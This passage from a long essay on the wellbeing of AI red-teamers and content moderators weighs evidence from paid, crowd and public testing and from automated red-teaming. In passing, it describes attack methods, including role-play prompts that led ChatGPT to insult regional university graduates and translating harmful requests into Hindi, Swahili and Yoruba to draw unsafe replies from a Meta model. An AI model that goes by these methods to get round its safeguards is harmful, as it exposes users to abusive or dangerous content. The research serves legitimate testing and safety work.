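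Talking to colleagues seems to help. In the 2024 survey, people who talked to colleagues about upsetting material scored 3.8 points lower for distress, and those who heard how their work helped users scored 3.1 points lower. These differences are larger than those for most other protections, and both kinds of support would be cheap to provide. However, these are only associations, and distress may itself make it harder for people to talk to anyone.

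None of these studies tested rotation between types of content, compulsory breaks or time limits, though researchers often recommend them. A trial would be simple to design. A company could randomly assign its moderators to two or four hours of disturbing material a day, with other work for the rest of the shift, and compare how they were doing six months later. Spence and DeMarco suggest that one reason the public hears of so few studies like this is that companies keep much of their research private, partly because the results could help moderators sue them.

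### Who owed the moderators care

Moderators have had some success in the courts. American moderators accused Facebook of failing to protect them from psychological injury, and the company settled. Gonzalez and Matias put companies' settlement payments to moderators with PTSD at tens of millions of dollars. These settlements did not require a court to decide whether the work made moderators ill, but a Spanish court ruled that one moderator's mental health condition was due to work.

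In Kenya, the argument is also about which company was responsible. An outsourcing firm, Sama, hired the moderators Meta used in Nairobi. A group of them say the job left them with lasting psychological harm, and Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, describes their legal fight as a test of whether Meta can avoid responsibility for their welfare because it never formally employed them. In one claim, 30 former moderators are suing Meta and Samasource, Sama's Kenyan company, for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings. One of them also accuses the companies of intimidation and of dismissing people who did not comply (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). These are allegations, and the wider dispute was still going on in mid-November 2026, when the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was calling for compensation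 and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms.

Spence, Bifulco and colleagues note that outsourcing moderation gives the client a degree of "plausible deniability" about harm to moderators. Meta's side of the argument has some merit, because a business doesn't normally owe an employer's duties to its suppliers' staff, and the firm that runs the office is best placed to notice that someone is unwell. But the client decides what needs moderating and benefits from the work. OSHwiki, a European reference site on workplace safety, attributes the risk to traumatic content combined with management by algorithm and insecure jobs. If that is right, some of the responsibility belongs to whoever sets the targets, and a moderator may struggle to prove who that was.

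### What carries over to unpaid testers

Human moderators assess roughly 700 to 2,000 items a day, according to Lewitzka and colleagues. Ordinary chatbot users see far less. At the rate raters found in BlenderBot 3's standard conversations, someone who had one twelve-message conversation a day would see an inappropriate message about once every two weeks, and many of those messages would only be rude. In the 2025 survey, moderators who saw distressing material weekly or monthly were hardly more distressed than those who saw it less often. This is mildly reassuring, but everyone surveyed was a moderator, so the survey can't show how either group compares with people who never see such material.

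The surveys therefore don't support applying moderators' risk of PTSD to casual users. A quarter of moderators scored above a threshold on a questionnaire, but this doesn't mean that a quarter of a chatbot's users will be traumatised. There is also no evidence here that a little exposure is safe, since none of these studies followed people who saw only one or two dreadful things.

Experiments show that a small amount of disturbing material can upset people for a while. Lewitzka and colleagues developed a simulation of moderation in which members of the public judge a few dozen pictures, most of them disturbing. It reliably leaves them more anxious and in a worse mood. Because the researchers measure mood before and after, this is better evidence of cause than the surveys provide, but it doesn't show that the effect lasts. Unlike someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe, the participants had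 also agreed to look at disturbing pictures.

The evidence on moderators is much more relevant to volunteers who test a great deal. Someone who spends every evening trying to get a model to describe child abuse sees disturbing material daily, and moderators' distress was clearly higher at that level of exposure. Nobody screened her before she began, she probably has no colleagues to talk to about it, and the developer may never tell her whether her reports helped anyone.

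Unpaid testers have one advantage over paid moderators in that they have no quota and can stop. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues cite a study that found low levels of secondary trauma among volunteer moderators. This fits the idea that being free to stop protects people, but volunteers may also see milder material, and those who suffered most may have quit before anyone surveyed them.

If an unpaid tester becomes ill, she is in a worse position than a moderator, who can at least argue about which company owed her care. The tester usually has only the developer's terms of use, and entrants to OpenAI's 2022 feedback contest gave up their claims for injury. She may also find it harder to get a diagnosis of PTSD. The American manual of psychiatric disorders accepts repeated or extreme exposure to the details of traumatic events as a possible cause, but Gauthier and colleagues point out that it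 excludes exposure through electronic media or pictures unless the exposure is related to work. A tester whose testing didn't count as work would therefore not meet the definition, even if she saw the same images and had the same nightmares as someone whose testing did.

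## What testing does to testers, and who bears most of it

Unlike content moderators, who judge material that other people made, testers have to help make the material they judge. Gillespie and colleagues describe how a tester takes on the persona of an adversary, such as an online harasser or a sex trafficker, invents a plan that this person might use against the system, and judges the reply. The tester may first have to research how such people behave. A tester might also take on a harmless persona, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants diet advice, to see whether the chatbot produces something dangerous.

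Testing could be worse for people than moderating, because a tester helps produce what she reads and may feel partly to blame for it. It could also be easier, because she often picks the subject and knows roughly what is coming. The few researchers who have studied testers directly have mostly studied paid ones.

### "Interactional labor"

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse and colleagues coin the term "interactional labor" for this work. The tester talks to a model while playing a malicious person, anticipates the harm that person could do, documents it, and starts again. The paper opens with a Boston Globe account by Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had done this work. They expected to remember one image, of a dead face held up by its hair, for far too long.

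Pendse and colleagues argue that helping to make such material carries risks that watching it does not. The main one is moral injury, lasting guilt or shame from doing, or failing to prevent, something against one's own moral code. Because little research on testers existed, they use evidence from other occupations.

American veterans who killed someone in war have more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers account for how much violence each veteran saw. Slaughterhouse workers have higher rates of depression and anxiety, and intrusive thoughts about the killing. Actors who played patients for medical trainees, including patients with depression or advancing cancer, began to notice similar symptoms in themselves. Other actors have had nightmares about things that happened only to their characters.

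The findings on veterans are the best evidence that doing something terrible is harder on people than seeing it, but those veterans had killed people. A tester who gets a chatbot to write a racist joke has usually hurt nobody else, and she did it so the developer could stop the chatbot from telling the joke to others. The slaughterhouse comparison has the same weakness, and slaughterhouse work is unpleasant for other reasons too.

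A much closer comparison is an experiment in which Slater and colleagues repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study in virtual reality. Participants had to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she got a memory question wrong. They knew she wasn't real, but their bodies still showed signs of stress. Participants who dealt with her only through text also showed signs of stress, though weaker ones. This is good evidence that people can find it stressful to mistreat something they know to be a machine. It doesn't show that the stress lasts, and much testing is very different from giving someone electric shocks.

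These analogies make it plausible that some testers suffer lasting harm, but they don't show how common it is. The remedies that Pendse and colleagues borrow also need checking, because McDonough and Lewitzka found one of them, imaginary bulletproof glass, ineffective.

### Fun, according to the reviewers

The most reassuring evidence comes from an early Anthropic project in which 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies out of a chatbot (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). Most of them earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, so they made at least California's minimum wage of $15.

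Anthropic interviewed people who had looked after moderators at large technology companies and followed much of their advice. It told workers what they might see and why it wanted the data. Workers didn't have to raise any particular subject, and the instructions encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. Anthropic also suggested taking breaks, going for a walk or talking to a friend over tea.

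Anthropic thought that the riskier job was reviewing, which meant reading and rating transcripts of other people's attacks. It gave that job only to a small group of workers it knew better, paid them at least $20 an hour, let them preview a transcript and skip it, and set up a chat channel where they could talk to the researchers and each other. The theory of interactional labor would imply roughly the opposite, since the attackers helped to produce the material and the reviewers only read it. Anthropic may still have been right, because attackers could avoid any subject that upset them, while reviewers got whatever the attackers had thought of.

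Ganguli and colleagues report, based on surveys and informal feedback, that the attackers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. However, the detailed scores they published come from the reviewers, not the attackers. Fifteen reviewers sent in 49 responses, rating ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The averages were 0.31 for upset, 0.24 each for ashamed, nervous and afraid, and 1.73 for attentive, the highest of the ten. One reviewer wrote, "These tasks are so fun, thank you". Pendse and colleagues cite the project as one in which red-teamers felt positive about their work. That is easy to conclude from the paper, but it goes further than the published scores support.

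An average this low can also include a few strongly negative responses. Across 49 responses, an average of 0.31 for upset comes to about 15 points, which could be fifteen responses from people who were slightly upset, or four from people who were very upset or nearly so. The researchers sent the survey out by hand and got replies only sporadically, so someone who had come to dislike the work may not have answered.

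The workload was very uneven too. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. A survey of typical attackers would therefore reveal little about the people who did most of the attacking.

### People who do it for a living

The findings are bleaker in *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a study of people who handle harmful content as part of their jobs. It surveyed 67 moderators, data labellers and red-teamers in the summer of 2023 and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming, and most of them also did other content work.

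Some testers reported moral injury, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness that lasted long after the work ended. One had to learn how people talked on white supremacist blogs and bring that language back to the team. Another described the job as scarring one's brain for money. Zhang and colleagues found that the better someone was at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce something harmful. One tester liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring to think "I didn't come up with this". That remark suggests that writing the prompt was part of what hurt, which supports Pendse and colleagues.

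The effects reported in the survey were milder than those in the interviews. Average sleep quality was between fair and good, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. People slept worse if they spent more time on the material, especially without a break, but the link was moderate, with uninterrupted hours accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation in sleep quality. The typical red-teamer spent 15 hours a week on such material, while most people in the survey spent at least 30, so full-time testing might be considerably worse.

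Zhang and colleagues then asked 14 content workers, in workshops, whether the findings were accurate. Moral injury was among the three findings they agreed with least. This is weak evidence against the theory, because only one participant gave AI testing as a role, and the others had less reason to recognise the problem.

Interviews with nine red-teamers show that some testers have suffered, including people with salaries and access to counselling. Nine people are far too few to show what share of testers suffer.

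### Forty-five minutes of insults

The most informative study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), took measurements before and after people tested a chatbot. Its participants were attending or had attended South Korean universities outside Seoul. Koreans have a derogatory word for these universities, *jibangdae*, and often assume that their graduates are less able. The prejudice affects hiring, dating and marriage, and many people think it fair because they regard a university place as a reward for effort.

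The researchers advertised on two Korean online forums, with a warning about offensive content, and 117 people responded. They asked applicants about bad experiences with the stereotype and screened them for symptoms of trauma. Seven had signs such as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness, so the researchers excluded them and gave them information about counselling. They chose 20 people and paid each $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or roughly $15 to $19 an hour.

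Each session began with a short lesson on AI bias and red-teaming. Participants then spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, insult people like themselves. Researchers with training in counselling psychology watched for distress, and participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay. The session ended with a guided breathing exercise, an interview and a debriefing.

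Participants drew heavily on their own lives. One who had worked as a private tutor asked ChatGPT to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then gossips about him to a friend. In the reply, the parent complained that the tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence. Of the 82 attempts, participants judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

The table compares how they felt before and after the task. Cohen's d is the average change divided by how much the change varied between people. The paper doesn't report the last two values, but they can be calculated from its test results.

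| Measure | Change | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Distress at that moment | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Stigma consciousness (how far someone expects others to judge them by the stereotype) | Rose | 0.71 |
| Collective self-esteem (how someone values their group and thinks others value it) | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 (a fall) |
| Positive feelings | No significant change | 0.08 (a fall) |

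By the usual conventions, the first two effects are large. If the changes in distress followed a bell curve, about 17 of the 20 people would have ended up more distressed than they began. The effect on collective self-esteem is much less certain. It was barely statistically significant, and with six measures tested, one borderline result in the expected direction is not very surprising. Kim and colleagues write that individual self-esteem remained stable, but a modest fall could easily go undetected in a study of 20 people.

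Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the insults instead of disputing them. Two felt hurt and tense and feared for their futures, and the other two felt drained and ashamed. The chatbot's fluency seems to have made these reactions worse, because several participants took its replies as a summary of what everyone secretly thought. One said, "When the AI speaks, it feels like the whole world is speaking to me."

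Testers could also be hurt when they failed to break the model. One was ashamed that he had kept presenting himself as inferior to get ChatGPT to agree. Others were relieved when the chatbot refused. Another participant felt guilty about presenting other people's experiences of discrimination as her own. A moderator who only read the same insults would be unlikely to have any of these feelings.

But 14 of the 20 participants said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. Many were proud of what they had found. They had rarely had a safe place to talk about the prejudice, and they liked that their work might protect other people from it. Most would gladly take part again. One participant admitted that the process had hurt, but thought such wounds had to accumulate for AI to become more ethical.

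The two sets of results are compatible, since people often want to continue something that upsets them. But the results weaken the argument that unpaid testers are safe because they can stop whenever they like. Testers with a strong sense of mission may be the least likely to stop, and unpaid testers have no psychologist monitoring them and no one to end the session after 45 minutes.

The study has serious limits, most of which Kim and colleagues acknowledge. It had no control group, so we can't tell whether participants would have been just as upset by testing for prejudice against other people, or by reading the same replies without having asked for them. The researchers took the final measurements right after participants had spent 45 minutes on the task, so they may have recorded a bad mood from reading abuse that passed within hours. They also excluded the applicants who seemed most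 at risk, so an open call to the public could do more harm than this carefully run session did.

### The people a harm targets

KAIST's participants were useful because they had faced prejudice. Some replies treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised graduates of regional universities to overcome it by their own efforts. Participants consistently judged this advice harmful, though an outsider might well read it as kind. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which members of the targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did.

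The people best placed to notice a harm are often the ones it hurts most. A tester from outside Korea could have read the insults about regional universities without much discomfort, but might have missed many of them.

Unpaid testers may look for the kinds of harm they have experienced through prejudice themselves, as people did in DeVos and colleagues' study. If they do, gay testers will probably read more than their share of homophobic replies, and Black testers more than their share of racist ones, even if nobody planned to divide the work that way.

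*Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) reports what some of the people concerned thought of such arrangements. The organisation Queer in AI invited people at a 2022 academic conference to redesign bias bounties. Some of the organisers had entered Twitter's contest the year before and were disappointed that its scoring missed common harms to queer people. They expected participants to suggest better scoring.

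Nine teams of about three to five people took part, and they criticized much more than the scoring. Six teams raised risks of participation. A tester might, for instance, reveal that he is gay by explaining why a reply insults gay people. Five raised concerns about how developers collect data about queer people. One of these teams noted that content filters miss slurs used only by small hate groups, so vulnerable users still see them. Other teams doubted that bounties worked or that everyone could take part in them.

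Dennler and colleagues conclude that bounties cannot work as checks on companies unless the communities concerned own the bounties. They also want communities to be able to refuse a system, which no company's scoring sheet allows. Only two teams discussed ownership and incentives, so this conclusion may reflect the organisers' views more than those of most participants. The participants were also unusual in that they could attend an academic conference, spoke English and knew enough about AI to criticise it in detail. If they felt that bounties gave them too little control, people without those advantages are unlikely to feel that they have more.

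### How pornography testing became women's work

An employer can also choose who gets the worst material. *Organization Matters*, the interview study of red-teamers in China, describes a technology company where checking AI-generated pornography gradually passed from a mostly male team to women. Men who said the work made them uncomfortable moved to other tasks or left. One who resigned had said it affected his sex life, and a manager believed it could damage men's health. Managers thought women were more stable and less likely to quit, so they gave the work to them, and according to an interviewee, women eventually did all of it.

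Meetings reinforced the pattern. They felt awkward when a man presented pornographic output and much more normal when a woman did, so it must have seemed natural to let a woman present it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one person, and only two of the people interviewed were women, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Other details in the study suggest that testers tend to have little power. In one organisation, the whole red team consisted of four part-time interns. In another, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers whose job was to defend the system. Earlier research cited in the study found that companies often treat ethical work on AI as a chore and hand it to women or other underrepresented staff.

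Managers at the Chinese company gave the women the job because they thought the women would put up with it, not because the women were better at recognising harmful pornography. That is much harder to defend than asking graduates of regional universities to look for prejudice against such graduates, because their knowledge is at least a reason for choosing them.

### Extraction or exclusion

Critics say companies take knowledge that marginalised testers gained by being mistreated, and give them more mistreatment in return. KAIST's results make this charge more serious, because participants left in a worse mood and also expected more prejudice from other people than they had an hour earlier. The $38 they were paid doesn't obviously make up for that.

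The main reply is that leaving these people out would not spare their group the insults. Someone would still release the chatbot, and graduates of regional universities would come across its prejudiced answers while asking for careers advice, without a warning or a debriefing. Far more people would see the insults, and few of them could get anything changed. It would also be patronising to exclude adults for their own protection when most of those who tried the work wanted to do more.

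One of Zhang and colleagues' red-teamers did not want "a team full of white guys" testing a feature, but pointed out that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself can have a long-term effect. Gillespie and colleagues raise a similar concern about companies that rely on minority employees to make up for a lack of diversity in the rest of their staff.

The reply about exclusion is stronger, but only if somebody acts on what the testers find. There is a decent case for asking a tester to take part if her distress leads to a fix that spares thousands of people the same insult. If nobody acts on her report, she has been hurt without making her group any safer. KAIST's participants hoped their work would make AI less prejudiced, but they had no way of making a developer use it.

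People from the group also don't have to do all the testing. Many of KAIST's participants found one scenario that worked and reused it with different characters. One used role-play in five of her eight attempts, casting the chatbot as a friend, an older manager and so on. Once she had written the first version, outsiders or software could have run the variations, and she could have judged a sample of the replies. This would lose some good follow-up questions, because participants said their best ones came from recognising a familiar kind of discomfort. But a developer could still use her experience without making her read every insult.

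### Nobody asked for the therapist

The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event had a therapist on call, but AI Village reports in its retrospective that "No one even asked", out of about 2,200 participants. It concludes that upsetting output is probably not a concern with text models that companies have released to the public. AI Village's founder, Cattell, also wrote that he knew of no case in which a model's output had disturbed a red-teamer.

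Cattell had taken the risk seriously. The organisers had first planned to use image generators but dropped them because they thought pictures had a much bigger psychological effect than text. Even with text, a participant at a trial event who told an open-source model the ages of their three children got back a detailed story about a child kidnapping. At DEF CON the organisers therefore avoided common triggers. These precautions may well have kept the weekend quiet. If so, the event shows little about what would happen without them.

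Gillespie and colleagues make the more basic objection that organisers may be mistaking a lack of use for a lack of need. Stigma keeps some people from seeing a therapist, and others don't know that one is available. It is also hard for someone at a hacker conference, with a queue behind her and a leaderboard in front of her, to say that a chatbot has upset her.

The fact that nobody asked the therapist for help is stronger evidence of little distress if distressed people were likely to ask. If d people are distressed and each has a chance q of asking, the chance that nobody asks is (1 − q)ᵈ. If half of distressed people would ask, even ten distressed participants would almost certainly have produced at least one request, so the absence of requests would be excellent evidence that hardly anyone was distressed. But if only one in fifty would ask, there would be a 13 per cent chance of no requests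 even with a hundred distressed people.

Studies of testers suggest that many do not seek help. Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' survey said that they had access to professional support, but 28 per cent had not used it. Only five of the nine red-teamers had. One interviewee hadn't felt affected enough to go, but another said that the wellbeing sessions were not for vendors' staff, and a third found therapy at work a waste of time because it excluded problems from outside work.

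The KAIST study is the most direct comparison, because its participants tested for 45 minutes and DEF CON's for 50. Five of KAIST's 20 participants had worrying reactions, and average distress rose sharply. Yet when the researchers offered to connect anyone with sustained distress to a mental health professional, nobody reported any. They may all have recovered, or some may have preferred not to mention it. Either way, counting only requests for help would have missed the earlier distress.

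The share of participants who had worrying reactions may have been lower than a quarter at DEF CON. Many people there spent their time on puzzles such as extracting a credit card number, and few were trying to make a machine insult their own background. Most probably had a good time. AI Village's evidence suggests that very few people had a crisis bad enough to seek help on the spot, but it can't rule out milder distress, or nightmares that began after they went home.

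Managers at the Chinese company similarly took women's willingness to stay as a sign that they could cope. Organisers can find out how testers feel by asking them. KAIST's main measure of distress was a single rating from 0 to 100. A participant could give this rating before the test, afterwards, and in reply to a message a month later, and it would take a few seconds each time.

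## Whether the public finds what other testers miss

Testing upsets some testers, so a developer needs a good reason to let the public do it. If employees, contractors or software would have found the same harms, members of the public were exposed to them unnecessarily. But without public testing, later users will encounter any harms that the other testers miss.

Suppose 1,000 people would encounter a certain fault in a public demo, and 100,000 would encounter it after the full launch. Let q be the chance that paid testing leads to a fix before launch, and f the chance that the demo does. With paid testing alone, the expected number of people who encounter the fault is (1 − q) × 100,000. With the demo alone, it is 1,000 + (1 − f) × 100,000. The demo results in fewer people encountering the fault only if f is more than one percentage point higher than q. If both are 50 per cent, the demo exposes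 1,000 more people than paid testing does. A developer can improve on either option by paying testers first and then running the demo, so that its users encounter only the faults those testers missed.

One point is easy to reach if the public is better at finding harms. But f also depends on whether the developer fixes what the public finds, which is much harder to show.

### What closed testing misses

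Red-teamers often know little about the people they are protecting. Few of those interviewed for *Organization Matters* used research on users to decide which harms to look for. When asked whom they were protecting, their answers included teenagers, people who believe things easily, and "only consumers". One expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords. That test is unlikely to catch bad advice to a lonely teenager, because the advice may not contain a forbidden word. Another interviewee thought that red-teamers who knew how the developers had trained a model looked for faults where its defenders expected them to.

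Outside experts can miss problems too. One company asked psychologists to help with a therapy chatbot. Their questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent the questions, and the company had to shorten them. The psychologists understood therapy but not how people behave with chatbots. A few dozen paid users could presumably have revealed this, so the example supports involving users but not launching to the public.

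*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reports that users often quickly notice serious problems that expert audits missed, as happened with Twitter's picture cropping. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) adds that some harms arise only once many people use a system. Both points are right, but the cases behind them are one-sided because we seldom hear about the faults that experts caught before users encountered them.

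Users also know things that experts don't. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), Solyst, Peng and colleagues asked 17 teenagers to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and its search suggestions. The teenagers drew on their hobbies, social identities and knowledge of fast-moving trends. In *WeAudit* (2025), 45 users looked for faults in image generators, and ten industry practitioners reviewed their reports. Park, Barreto and colleagues write in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) that those users found subtle failures that others had overlooked, and that the practitioners considered the reports useful.

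The teenagers were paid $10 an hour. Much of the other evidence that outsiders notice more also comes from paid participants, including the KAIST study of regional prejudice. This evidence supports testing by a wider range of people, but a developer can hire them.

### Where different testers look

The best direct comparison comes from Google DeepMind. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) paid 225 people to test a chatbot under detailed instructions, which named a rule for the chatbot to break and sometimes a group for it to insult. They then compared a sample of these conversations with samples from three other sources: Anthropic's early crowdworker project, the 2023 DEF CON event, and conversations in which ordinary users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. Each sample contained about 3,200 to 4,000 conversations, which software sorted into 20 topics.

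The table gives some of the topics as a share of each sample, calculated from the published counts. The last row measures how closely each group's choice of topics matched ordinary users' complaints. It adds up the smaller of the two shares for each of the 20 topics, so identical distributions would score 100 per cent.

| Topic | Anthropic's crowdworkers | DEF CON's public | STAR's paid testers | Ordinary users' complaints |
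|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Image analysis and software | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13.5% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Personal and financial data | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Medicine and wellness | 3.7% | 3.8% | 14.2% | 3.9% |
| Match with ordinary users' complaints | 30% | 45% | 31% | |

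The public at DEF CON came closest to matching ordinary users, but the match was still under half. People at a contest behave like contestants rather than ordinary users, so a developer will not learn what goes wrong in ordinary use by inviting the public to attack its model for an afternoon.

The comparison has some serious weaknesses. The groups tested different models, and STAR's testers looked for bias because their instructions told them to. They also could not upload files, which real users often can. The red-team samples include failed attempts, so they show only where people looked for harms. An ordinary user may flag a reply just because it is useless. Bad code is usually annoying rather than harmful, so the 13.5 per cent for images and software may include very little that would have hurt anyone. Bad advice is more worrying because it can do serious damage, and none of the red teams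 spent much time on it.

### Finding a harm and recognising it

STAR also tested whether people are better at finding harms aimed at their own group. Members of the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the rule against hate speech in 50 per cent of the conversations they rated, compared with 41 per cent for outsiders. Members were more likely to object to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. For discriminatory stereotypes as a whole, the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

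But members of a group were no better than outsiders at getting the chatbot to insult that group. If that holds generally, it strengthens the case for letting outsiders or software provoke the insults and asking members of the group to judge only a sample of them.

The public and professionals can disagree even more sharply. In the Adversarial Nibbler challenge, 88 people submitted about 1,500 images they considered harmful, and five professional raters checked each one. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants labelled 407 images as stereotypes or bias. At least one rater used that label for 150 images, but three or more raters agreed on it for only 3. The counts for sexually explicit images were much closer, at 821 for participants and 769 for raters.

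Either the public noticed hundreds of biased images that professionals missed, or it saw bias where there was little. The researchers suspect that people's backgrounds explain much of the gap, and they admit that the 14 raters were probably less diverse than the participants. Some raters may also have given the same image a different label. What the public finds is still hard to count, because the total depends almost entirely on who checks it.

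The public is a poor judge of technical dangers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people without training may be unable to tell whether an answer about nuclear reactors or computer attacks is dangerous. In its analysis, harm ratings of requests with the same dangerous meaning sometimes differed by 100 points because of the wording.

### Did anyone fix anything?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough review of red-teaming, examined six exercises, including DEF CON's, and 104 research papers. Its findings are fairly discouraging. The exercises had different and often vague aims, and their organisers followed no common standard for what to report. Only three of the exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour they had found.

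None of the six led a developer to withhold a model. Developers proposed or made changes, but often gave so few details that outsiders could not tell whether the changes had worked. Gillespie and colleagues likewise say it is unclear how many of the problems that red teams identify have been mitigated. So nobody outside the companies can reliably estimate f, the chance that a public test leads to a fix. Developers may have fixed many faults without saying so, but a developer that defends a public demo by citing its benefits to later users should be able to list some of those benefits.

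The review also found that crowds with little time tend to look for whatever is easy to produce. Crowdworkers and event participants had about 30 to 50 minutes for a task, while two of the expert exercises lasted six or seven months. None of the six exercises gave a crowd both broad instructions and plenty of time. Public events may therefore have a poor record partly because of how organisers ran them.

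Feffer and colleagues found that each of the six exercises they reviewed revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This is good evidence for creative testing in general, but it doesn't show much about whether the testers have to be members of the public, because most of the exercises relied on experts, employees, paid crowdworkers or software.

### Letting software do it

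In automated red-teaming, one model writes test requests, the system under test answers them, and another model grades the answers. The first model can use the grades to decide what to try next, and the cycle can repeat thousands of times overnight without anyone having to read the replies. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) makes the usual argument for automation, which is that manual testing is slow, expensive and inconsistent, and can overlook whole lines of attack.

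In several 2025 studies cited by Gaikwad (2026) in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, automated attackers found more weaknesses than people did on standard tests, and did so faster and at lower cost. However, Gaikwad objects that such tests begin with a fixed list of harms. Software can search that list more thoroughly than any person, but it cannot detect that a harm is missing from it.

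He compares this with pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that measure blood oxygen. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. More measurements of light-skinned people would not have exposed the fault.

Gaikwad then ran his own test. He gave a freely available Meta model 75 harmful requests in English and got no unsafe replies. When he used software to translate the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, the model gave unsafe replies to 35 of the 375 translated requests, or 9.3 per cent. Software also graded the replies, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. The numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

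This result supports his argument, but it also shows how little human help the software may need. The whole test ran on one laptop in about two hours. A person only had to suggest trying Yoruba, and one well-informed adviser could have done that without a thousand Yoruba speakers having to see the unsafe replies. Gaikwad accepts that his argument would fail if software confined to an English-centred list found local harms as often as local people do.

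The choices people make beforehand also affect automated tests. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 22,500 automated attacks, varying only the written instructions, and found that the instructions significantly affected how often the attacks succeeded. The researchers conclude that instructions limit which harms a test can find, so the person who writes them is still partly responsible for what the software misses.

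A developer might try to get round this by using software to simulate a varied public. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and concluded that the simulations were unreliable substitutes. The study was about how well AI agents complete tasks for people, so it doesn't directly measure how well simulated users would find harms, but it suggests that a developer should check them against real users before relying on them.

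People and software can also work together. Park and colleagues had 71 people test a shopping chatbot with and without AI help. The help raised their average success rate from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent and led them to try a wider range of attacks. But they often accepted the AI's verdicts and draft reports with little change. A developer that recruits people for their judgement gains less than it expects if they defer to the software.

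### Whether automation spares people

Automated testing should spare people distress, since a model can process large numbers of vile replies in their place. A developer might reasonably accept it for that reason, even if it found slightly fewer harms than the public.

Gillespie and colleagues doubt this would happen. They think people will always have to make some of the judgements, because harm is contested and standards change. If everyone believes that machines do the work, the remaining workers become less visible, and companies may spend less on looking after them. One tester in *Organization Matters* said that he and his colleagues labelled harmful material to train the tools that were supposed to spare them from labelling it, which he compared to the chicken and the egg.

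The remaining work may also be more unpleasant. Park's unaided testers got a bad reply in 4 per cent of attempts, whereas someone who checks only what the software has flagged may see one nearly every time. Suppose five reviewers replace 100 testers, and each sees ten times as much harmful material as a tester did. Total exposure falls by half, but five people now see the material all day, and surveys of content moderators found the most distress among those exposed daily.

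This is still probably an improvement, because a developer can screen, pay and look after five reviewers, which it can't do for 100,000 anonymous users. Gillespie and colleagues predict that companies will cut support as they automate, but they offer no figures to show that this has happened. Their warning is nonetheless a good reason to count the reviewers before describing a test as automated.

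### Which harms need the public

Developers don't need the public's help to find harms the developers can already describe. If a developer knows its model might produce slurs, nudity or private data, software can search for them and paid reviewers can check a sample. Testing for dangerous technical information calls for specialists, partly because ordinary people can't judge it.

Testing for insults and stereotypes that depend on local or group knowledge requires people with that knowledge. They can be paid and prepared for the work, and evidence from STAR suggests that they can often judge material someone else produced.

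The case for using the public is much stronger when harm comes from how people use a system in practice, as with bad advice or harms that build up over months of conversation. *Reality Check* (2025) says that public testers are there to reveal real-world failures and unintended uses that experts may not anticipate. A developer could begin by paying a few hundred people to use the system for their own purposes. This would miss very rare faults, and it might miss what people do when they think nobody is watching. It is hard to find those problems without exposing some of the wider public to them, and otherwise developers usually learn about them from the victims. Auditors interviewed for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) wanted to involve affected people earlier for a similar reason, and the study notes that databases of AI incidents mostly record harm after it has happened.

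## What developers owe the people who test for them

Because some harms appear only when ordinary people use a system, developers will keep learning from people they don't pay. The four positions disagree about whether that is fair, but they agree on much of how developers should behave. The developers' own case already assumes that they will warn people honestly, let them leave and be willing to fix the problems that are found.

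### Before the first user arrives

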